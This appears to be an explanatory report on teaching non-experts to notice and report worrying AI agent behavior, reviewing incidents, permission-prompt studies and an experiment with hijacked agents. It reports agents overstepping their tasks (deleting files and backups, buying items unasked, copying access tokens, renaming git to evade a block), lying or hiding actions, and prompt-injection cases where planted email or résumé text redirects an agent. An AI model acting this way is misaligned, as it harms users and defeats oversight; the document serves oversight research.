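# Teaching non-expert users to recognize and report worrying AI agent behavior

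## What a worrying act looks like and what a report must achieve

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending mail, buying things, editing files or running commands on a computer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has specified. People without technical training now give these systems access to their inboxes and documents, and sometimes their payment cards. Most of these users cannot read the agent's code or understand much of its records. But they are often the first people in a position to notice that an agent has gone wrong, and companies often ask them to report it.

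In an ordinary case from November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to renumber the pages of an old set of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he returned from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, a storage service that keeps old versions, and publicized the incident as a warning. Claude's apology included the words "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

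Anthropic is the *vendor*, the company that makes the agent or the model inside it. The *deployer* is the business or person that puts an agent to work and is responsible for its use. Baude was the deployer if he set Claude up on his own computer, and the university was if it supplied the program to its staff. Baude was also the *user*, who gives the agent its tasks or sees its results. His students, who stood to lose the syllabus of a course in progress, were *bystanders*, people affected by an agent's actions who neither run it nor use it. Bystanders can also be much further removed from the user. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore the place.

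### Worrying behavior and ordinary error

If Claude had put the wrong number on page 40, it would have made an ordinary error in the task Baude set, but deleting the syllabus was outside that task altogether. An agent's behavior is worrying when it exceeds what someone asked or allowed it to do (*overreach*), when it misstates or hides what it did, or when it follows an outsider's instructions. An agent that obeys instructions an outsider planted in material it reads is a *hijacked agent*.

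An ordinary error, made within the assigned task, can still be grave. In one incident from the same collection, a coding agent wrote a login check backwards, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went out with the flaw. Overreach can accompany competent work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a matter of authorization rather than capability, since an agent can finish the job and still do damage through steps the user never sanctioned. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs near his home, it bought a dozen on his card for about $31.

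*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) counts an action as overeager when it goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect. This is probably the most usable test for a layperson, since it doesn't require judging code. Some cases are unclear, however, and the AI judges in the study could mark a verdict as a tough call when the action was close to the limit of the user's mandate. In one test situation, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. If an agent went ahead and fixed the code, some users would be grateful, while others would be alarmed to find their files changed.

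Intent is a worse test because users would have to report something they cannot see. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a dispute over Claude's poor work on machine learning research. One user, Pietro Schirano, accused the model of trying to sabotage such work "at every stage." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is running, but had limited some research skills in training. Schirano could see only that the work came out badly, which fits either explanation.

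Hiding needs similar caution, because an agent can mislead without saying anything false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a person's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. "I have renumbered the pages" would have misled the user in this way if the renumbering had gone well and the agent had not mentioned the deletions.

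### Four degrees of visibility

How much a user can contribute depends on how much of the act is visible. Sometimes the result is enough. Baude needed no expertise to see that his files were missing, and the journalist could see a grocery charge. An unrequested message is just as plain, although its recipient may see it before the user does. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent an invented police tip. An officer reading such a tip would have little reason to suspect that an AI agent sent it. Users can also see the result too late. Another user asked Claude to clean up a computer desktop and could not see which files it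 was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

In other cases the result looks innocent until someone compares it with the agent's own account. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Either statement alone would have seemed fine, and a trusting person may not bother to compare them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides some tentative evidence of this from an experiment in which AI agents dealt with a simulated customer. The customer's initial trust had little effect on how often the agents lied, but higher trust made a lie less likely to be detected. Because the customer was also a program, the result suggests only a hypothesis about people.

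Some acts leave a trace only in the *activity log*, the record of the steps an agent took, in whatever form the user can see it. Lim and Neo cite a case from OpenAI in which a user asked only that a stalled job be kept alive, and the model copied access tokens, which work much like passwords, to another machine to restart it. Without the log, the user would see only that the job was running. Even a user who opens the log may not recognize a worrying act. An Anthropic model got around a block on the programming tool git by giving the tool a second name, "G", and a layperson scrolling past that line would have no reason to stop. The log must also have captured the act. *Overeager Coding Agents* requires logging of every relevant channel, because a judge cannot rule on an action that the observer missed.

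Some worrying acts leave nothing for the user to see. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail agent that reads a malicious email, sends the user's data to the attacker and then deletes the evidence. It also describes an agent that screens job applications and follows a hidden note in one résumé, after which the manager receives a shortlist that looks like any other. Telling users to be vigilant doesn't help with such acts, so the vendor or the deployer has to detect them.

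The same act can fall under different conditions depending on how someone has set up the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the deployment, not only on the model. If Claude had shown Baude a list of the files it was about to delete, he could have recognized the syllabus by name.

### How often people are right when they raise a flag

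Four rates describe how well people detect and report worrying acts. The *hit rate* is the share of worrying acts that people notice, and the miss rate is the share they don't. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless acts that they flag. The *base rate* is the share of all acts that are worrying. The *reporting rate* is the share of people who report something after noticing it, out of all those who notice something.

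A worked example shows how they combine. Suppose people use an agent in 1,000,000 sessions, 1,000 of which contain something worrying, and users wrongly flag 1% of the harmless sessions. These numbers are illustrative. Only the hit rate, 8.6%, was measured, in a 303-person experiment by Li and colleagues on noticing a hijacked agent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worrying sessions | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |
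| Harmless sessions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,076 | 989,924 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,076 flags, 86 are true, which is under 1%. Users who wrongly flag only one harmless session in a hundred still produce more than a hundred false flags for each true one, because harmless sessions are so much more common. In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are true is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

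By the same formula, if users caught all 1,000 worrying sessions with the same false alarm rate, the share of true reports would rise only to about 9%. Cutting false alarms to one in a thousand, with the hit rate still at 8.6%, would bring it to about 8%. So a lesson that makes people more suspicious of everything can easily lower the share of the vendor's reports that are true.

These results leave the real figures uncertain. Missing files are surely easier to notice than a hijacked agent, so 8.6% is likely too low for acts with a visible result. The base rate is even harder to estimate. In Lim and Neo's 900 tests, the behavior under study appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending mostly on the situation, and the researchers had designed those situations to elicit it. Wang and colleagues counted what people had documented publicly, and they explicitly do not treat their counts as estimates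 of how often agents fail.

### Why many weak observers can find a repeated fault

A low hit rate is less of a problem when many people encounter the same fault. If each person has an 8.6% chance of noticing it and 50 people encounter it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − 0.086)^50, or about 99%.

The vendor learns of the problem, however, only if someone who notices it also reports it. If only 5% of those who notice report, each person's chance of doing both is 0.086 × 0.05, or 0.0043, and the chance of at least one report from 50 people falls to about 19%. Raising that chance back to 99% would take nearly 1,100 people. Only the product of the two rates matters here, so doubling the reporting rate helps exactly as much as doubling the hit rate, and the reporting rate in this example has far more room to grow. If it were 50%, the same 50 inattentive people would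 produce at least one report about 89% of the time.

This calculation depends mainly on the assumption that observers notice faults independently. If everyone noticed the same 8.6% of faults and nobody noticed the rest, fifty observers would do no better than one. The mail agent that deletes its evidence comes close to this case, since every victim has equally little to look at. Differences in skill between observers don't lower the chance that someone notices. A group with a few sharp observers and many careless ones is at least as likely to include someone who notices as a uniform group with the same average detection rate.

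The fault must also recur, and there is fair evidence that many do. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports that three of four coding agents destroyed the same old settings file when given the same tidying-up request. Lim and Neo found that each of the three models they tested did worst of the three on a different fault: DeepSeek V4 Pro on using a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra on getting around file protections, and Kimi K3 on treating questions as instructions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* why we should expect such patterns. A flaw in a model's training or in a developer's standing instructions is present wherever the model is used, and can cause a whole class of incidents.

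Finally, someone has to receive the reports and recognize which ones concern the same thing. If users reported 5% of their flags, true and false alike, the million sessions above would yield about 504 reports, of which roughly four would be true. Those four might stand out if they all described the same vanished folder, but if they described unrelated acts, they would look much like the other 500. Similar reports don't prove there is a real problem, because many users can misread the same harmless feature in the same way.

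This arithmetic doesn't apply to one-off acts, because no second user sees them. An attacker may write one email for one victim, and the waiting-list agent may never use that booking system again. With a single observer, the chance of a report is 0.43%, or about one in 230.

### What a report is for

A report can serve to stop harm now, to repair the product or to inform others, and each purpose calls for a different reader. Stopping harm requires someone with power over the agent, usually the user or the deployer's technical staff, to act quickly. Some acts are too fast for any report. Wang and colleagues record a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Others leave time to respond. A Meta employee saw an agent deleting her email, but stop commands from her phone had no effect, and more than 200 messages were gone by the time she reached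 her computer and ended the process. An Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending out technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. An urgent report needs to include little more than which agent is involved and what it is doing. A false alarm often causes only a pause.

Repair is slower and needs far more detail. In September 2026, by Cross's account, a developer told a coding agent to change only a test copy of some files, and it deleted about 48,000 real ones in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mishandled a junction, a folder entry that leads to another folder, which is a cause an engineer can act on. Baude's loss looked much the same to the user, but the public account does not establish whether Claude misread the request, had a faulty file tool or held permissions that were too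 broad. To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. A lay user can hardly supply all that, but can report the time, the request and the unexpected result, which is enough for the vendor to find the right log if the vendor has kept it.

Informing others means reaching people who were not there, such as other users, other deployers, researchers and regulators. Near misses are worth reporting for this purpose too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI *incident* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to property. It defines an AI *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Baude's case falls somewhere between the two because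 Dropbox undid the loss, but his warning was still useful to anyone about to give an agent access to a folder without a backup.

A report that serves one of these purposes may do little for another, and the purposes sometimes conflict. Baude's warning came too late to stop the deletion. Anthropic notified the government agencies whose websites Claude had misused but withheld their names and some details from the public, partly because a fuller account could have exposed weaknesses in the agencies' systems.

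## Approving an agent's commands one by one

An agent can ask the user to approve or refuse an action before taking it. This request, called a *permission prompt*, lets the user stop the agent before it does any harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched with permission prompts as its main safeguard. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the agent could originally read files and run a few commands it recognized as safe without asking, but needed permission to change a file or run almost anything else. The user saw the command and could approve it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking about similar commands.

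Approving commands one by one works only if the user can tell from the text what each command will do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that human approval is workable in Claude Code only because the average user is a developer who "can read bash", a language for computer commands. The article says that nobody should expect an office worker to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders.

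Even users who know bash can't always judge a command from the approval prompt. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

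### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct test of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

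Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, about 5%, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in their sessions and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the firm randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Still, fatigue probably explains much of the difference.

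In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because dangerous commands are rare and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly everything. It is more worrying when compared with the experiment, where testers late in a session refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time, close to the 3% of all commands that ordinary users refuse. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that after enough prompts, the content of a command has little effect on whether users approve it.

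### Approval fatigue

This loss of attention is usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic saw it within weeks of launching Claude Code. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Software workers also report approving requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster." People tend to overstate their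 own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is likely lower than 48%.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives no support to the idea that a talk about the dangers of agents will make people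 read their approval prompts.

Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check.

### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

Anthropic's study gives one overall rate, but the results of a 2026 browser game are broken down by type of danger. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev introduced the game in *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* and reported the results of more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The average player missed a third of the threats, but the miss rate varied widely by type.

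| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project | Opening the file that holds cloud credentials | 35.0% |

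Players missed `npm run analyze` more than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside address, and its text was on the screen just above the prompt. This was one of three threats in the game that used a harmless-sounding script name. Players missed these three 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code.

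Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time. It starts with the same letters as the command that wipes a whole disk, but it only deletes files that the project can regenerate. They refused 43% of the time to let the agent end a program to free up its network port, and 59% of the time to let it fetch packages from a company's internal server. Many players seem to have judged commands by how alarming they looked, which would explain both the false alarms on `rm -rf dist/` and the misses on "analyze".

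About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, which makes some of the good scores less impressive. In real work, each needless refusal slows the agent down, and scalex.dev expects that users who keep running into this problem will eventually become less careful. Some commands had no right answer. For example, players split almost evenly on whether to let the agent read a personal settings file where only some developers keep passwords.

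### Why the testers missed so much more than the players

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the players missed about a third. The setting probably explains much of the gap, though the players may have been more skilled or their threats easier to spot. The players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas a tester saw one in a whole session. The game also froze for a couple of seconds after a mistake, so players learned of it at once, while a real user who approves a bad command may never find out.

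The game's absolute numbers are also hard to apply to other settings because the players chose to play, many presumably after seeing it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and the clock forced them to rush. The differences between threats are more useful, since everyone faced the threats under the same conditions.

The testers' situation could have biased the result in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may try harder. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, and a strange command in an artificial environment may have seemed like part of the exercise.

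Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it announced in the article that automated review would replace manual approval as the default on several Claude Code plans. It didn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Nor did it give a false alarm rate, meaning how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because users had mostly chosen between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and may have chosen to suit the work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

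Willison (2026), an outside developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by attackers. His assessment seems about right. The exact figure of 13.6% deserves little weight, but the surveys by researchers outside Anthropic make it hard to doubt that technically trained people approve a great deal without reading it.

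### People who cannot read the commands

Neither the study nor the game was designed to test people without technical training, but there is little reason to expect that they would do better with the same raw commands. They might refuse more often because they understood less, but that would block useful work along with the dangerous commands. The "analyze" script would be especially hard for them, because recognizing the danger requires knowing that a short, familiar command can run any code.

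An approval prompt can describe an action in ordinary words instead of showing the raw command. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action after reading a plain description that included details such as the recipient or the amount of money. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

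Approval rates varied greatly by action. Only 21% of this group let the agent announce publicly that the user was traveling, and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet or read recent bank transactions. But 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it, so approving it doesn't show that someone wasn't paying attention. Excluding the call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

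This is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but plain wording doesn't explain the whole difference. More than a third of the actions in the simulation were overreach, the session took about 11 minutes, and no real money or data was at risk. The browser game is a fairer comparison because it had a similar share of threats, and its hit rate was also similar. Yan does show that people with no software background can often recognize an unwanted consequence if the prompt states it. They don't need to know bash to understand "permanently delete an old work timesheet." But the session was too short to show whether they would still read the prompts after a month.

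### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. In Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do before it starts, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan. Anthropic introduced this partly because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and it finds that they most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 51% when it changed more than they had requested, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Laypeople are at less of a disadvantage when judging whether an agent is doing what they asked, since knowing what you asked for takes no technical skill.

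The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, which they seem not to do with most prompts. They need to engage to catch anything, but the rate doesn't measure how many worrying plans they catch. Nobody planted faulty plans and counted how many the users caught, and people also reject plans because they have thought of something to add or prefer another approach. If 10 of every 100 plans contained something worrying, users who rejected 39 might have caught all 10 or none.

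Experiments on plan review give mixed results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Involving users helped to fix flawed plans and execution mistakes, but it didn't make their trust better match whether the outcome was right. The researchers suspect that wrong plans misled people by looking plausible. User involvement also sometimes made a plan worse. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 spreadsheet users tried a planning tool. They preferred it and needed less back-and-forth afterward, but their finished workbooks were not notably different.

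A plan also covers only what the agent says it will do. After the user approves the plan, the agent may still overreach, or an outsider may hijack the agent. Baude, the law professor whose notes Claude deleted, would presumably have approved a plan to renumber the pages, but that approval probably would not have prevented the deletion.

Some researchers therefore propose checking during the work, but less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so that the user can judge related actions together. In a 48-person experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that 81% of participants preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. This preference doesn't show that they would catch more problems that way.

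Reducing the number of prompts didn't improve detection in Yan's simulation. For a second group, an AI model automatically approved 8 of the harmless actions and left 10 for the user, including all the overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that decided on all 18 actions. Fatigue may not have had time to set in, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day. A third group could set general rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. This group felt about as much in control as the others.

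### Leaving the decision to an automated check

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they can't see into and have little control over. Anthropic has moved toward automated review. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode later became the starting mode on every Claude Code plan, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams. Many people without technical training will therefore see few permission prompts, if any. Auto mode's check compares an action with what the user asked for and blocks it if it looks destructive or unauthorized. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

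The check had an 11% miss rate in the 1,053-person study, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a general request to clean something up as permission for a drastic step the user had never mentioned. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

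Users are well placed to correct that kind of mistake because they know what they meant. But when the check wrongly approves an action, the user sees no prompt and has to notice the problem while the agent is working or afterward.

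## A 303-person experiment on noticing a hijacked agent

Li and colleagues tested how often people notice a problem when no approval prompt appears. On a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), 303 people did realistic tasks with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Some played a manager choosing between job applicants, while others answered emails or compared ways to get across town. The mail program worked, the résumés were ordinary PDFs, and a short tutorial encouraged everyone to concentrate on the task.

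Each participant did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The researchers recruited people online and dropped 26 of the original 329 for rushing, using the wrong agent or giving low-quality answers. The remaining 303 were not typical of the public. Of these, 89% had a university degree, 39% worked in IT or another technical job, and about half used AI every day.

In five tasks, an outsider had hidden instructions in something the agent read. Three others exploited the agent's memory, and in the last, an outsider had tampered with the description of a tool the agent relied on. Participants saw at most the consequences. A cover letter contained an odd foreign spelling, a medical report overstated how depressed a patient was, and a taxi fare comparison listed one company's price as $10 too high. In another task, the agent booked a flight and passed on details of the user's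 heart surgery from an earlier, unrelated errand. This was not strictly a hijacking, because no outsider had planted an instruction, but the user still had to notice it.

Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each task. They could answer yes, no or unsure. Both yes and unsure counted as noticing, and anyone who gave either answer had to describe what had seemed odd.

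### What the warnings changed

Each participant was assigned one of three types of warning. The first group saw a notice once, at the start, much like a cookie banner. The second group saw a small icon and a reminder with every response from the agent. The third group was interrupted by a dialog box when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

| Warning | People | Tasks in which they noticed something | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
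| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-time notice | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every response | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues usually present these figures as shares of people, but the percentages only match shares of tasks. The 183 people in the first group did 549 tasks, and 47 of those is 8.6%, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed something in at least one of their tasks. So more participants noticed something than "8.6% of users" suggests, although any single attack was very likely to go unnoticed.

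Noticing something odd was also much easier than working out what had happened. In the first group, participants correctly described the attack in 2.7% of tasks, about a third of those in which they noticed anything. With the interrupting alert, the figure seems to have been 17.2%, though the paper labels these two numbers inconsistently. Participants who noticed something but didn't correctly describe the attack may have sensed a problem without identifying it, or spotted an ordinary mistake unrelated to the attack.

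The one-time notice did clearly worse than the other two warnings, which is unsurprising since only 24% of the people who got it remembered seeing it. The difference between the reminder and the alert is less certain, because 36 tasks against 45, out of 180 each, could easily be chance. It is also unclear how the researchers assigned people to groups. They describe random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their tables list 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages fit the tables. If they added people to the first group later, the comparison is weaker than a properly randomized one.

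The alert would also be hard to reproduce in a real product. The researchers knew where the attacks were, but a vendor would need software that could recognize suspicious output. With such software, the vendor could often block the action instead of asking the user to consider it. Even with the alert, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks, presumably including many where they had just dismissed a warning. People who approve permission prompts without reading them seem to treat other dialog boxes the same way.

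The alert helped most in tasks where users could easily check the agent's work. It raised noticing from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task, and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task where the agent invented its citations. The increase was only from 7.9% to 15% for the taxi fares and from 9.3% to 15% for the mail agent. A user who stops to look can see a strange word in a letter, but can't tell from the screen that a fare is $10 too high. These percentages come from very few people. If the 60 participants in the alert group were spread evenly across the tasks, about 20 did each one, so 15% is three people.

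The experiment's biggest gap is that it had no harmless tasks. Every participant worked with a compromised agent in all three tasks, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a person who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score. Both stronger warnings may have made people more likely to call any behavior odd, even when it was harmless. That would matter a great deal when worrying acts are rare, as they presumably are in ordinary use.

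The questionnaire may also have given people a hint. In the published example, the question about noticing comes just before one that discloses the manipulation and asks how serious it is. If participants filled in these forms one after another, they already knew about the manipulation in the first task when they answered about the second and third. This would raise the measured rates of noticing, so the true rates may be even lower.

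### Who noticed

Before the tasks, 97% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI to do its work accurately, about three-quarters felt confident that they could spot its problems, and about as many said they often double-checked its output. Neither their confidence nor their reported double-checking predicted whether they noticed anything during the tasks. In the researchers' analysis, people with high confidence noticed something in 8.0% of tasks and people with lower confidence in 8.9%, and the rates for frequent and infrequent checkers were nearly identical.

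The survey had asked about errors and unexpected behavior in general, though, and someone can be good at catching wrong dates and still miss a hijacking. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with surveys such as the one in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which asks people how easy it is, or would be, to notice various failures, because people can't report the failures they missed.

Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else under all three warnings. In one programming task, none of them noticed that the agent had recommended a malicious software package, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox." They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's work and assume the agent did it honestly. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Over the whole experiment, professionals noticed something in about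 12% of their tasks and the others in about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. It's safer to conclude that technical knowledge didn't help. That is a little encouraging for people without it, who weren't at any obvious disadvantage when the evidence was a letter or a price instead of a line of code.

Noticing was most strongly linked to finding the agent's work inconsistent with expectations. Participants noticed something in 24% of tasks where they rated the output as barely or not at all consistent with what they expected, compared with 7% of other tasks. Low trust during the task went with a similar difference. But people gave these ratings after finishing the task, and anyone who had seen something odd would naturally rate the output as less consistent and less trustworthy. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that trainers should teach people to form an expectation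 before they look at the result, though that may be good advice. Perhaps more surprisingly, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks where the output failed to match their expectations. They may have attributed the mismatch to the agent's limited ability.

Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the manipulated medical report as the most serious case, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. But in the published example, they gave such ratings after learning of the manipulation, so they may have recognized the danger of a false diagnosis only in hindsight.

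### Whether being deceived teaches people to notice

Based on their results, the researchers propose a "security flight simulator," in which people work with a deceptive agent in a safe setting and learn from their mistakes. They offer HAT-Lab as a first version. Their main evidence is that over 90% of one group said yes when asked whether they would be more cautious with agents in the future.

Li and colleagues describe this group in two different ways. Their introduction calls them "deceived users," which suggests people who fell for the attacks. The abstract and the detailed results describe them as people who noticed an attack, and the detailed results give the figure only for those who had the reminder or the alert. The second description is almost certainly right, since it accompanies the data. This makes the figure weaker support for the argument, because people who had already noticed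 an attack needed the lesson least.

The researchers also did not measure whether anyone got better at noticing manipulations. Participants said they would be more careful, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt such statements, since people who had said beforehand that they often checked an AI's work noticed no more than the rest. It is also unclear whether the simulator was what persuaded them. The questionnaire had disclosed at least some of the manipulations before they answered, so a written explanation alone might have had the same effect.

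The experience may have taught some participants the wrong lesson, since those who missed the attacks often came away trusting AI more, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional, who took the alert as evidence of a well-run system, said it "improved my overall sense of safety." A simulator would therefore have to make very sure that people find out when it has fooled them. Vendors should consider that adding a reassuring security icon to an agent may also increase trust among users who miss attacks.

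There is also slight evidence for the idea. People who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't. This correlation fits the view that bad experiences teach people something, but cautious people may just remember more problems. A proper test would train half of a group, wait some weeks, and then give everyone new tasks, most of them harmless. Researchers have run long trials of this kind on phishing training, and the simulator should be tested the same way before an employer spends money on it.

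### Watching the agent work

While HAT-Lab's participants mostly judged what an agent had produced, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what people notice as they watch an agent work in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates people into a choice they might not otherwise make. One site had a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the user's data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

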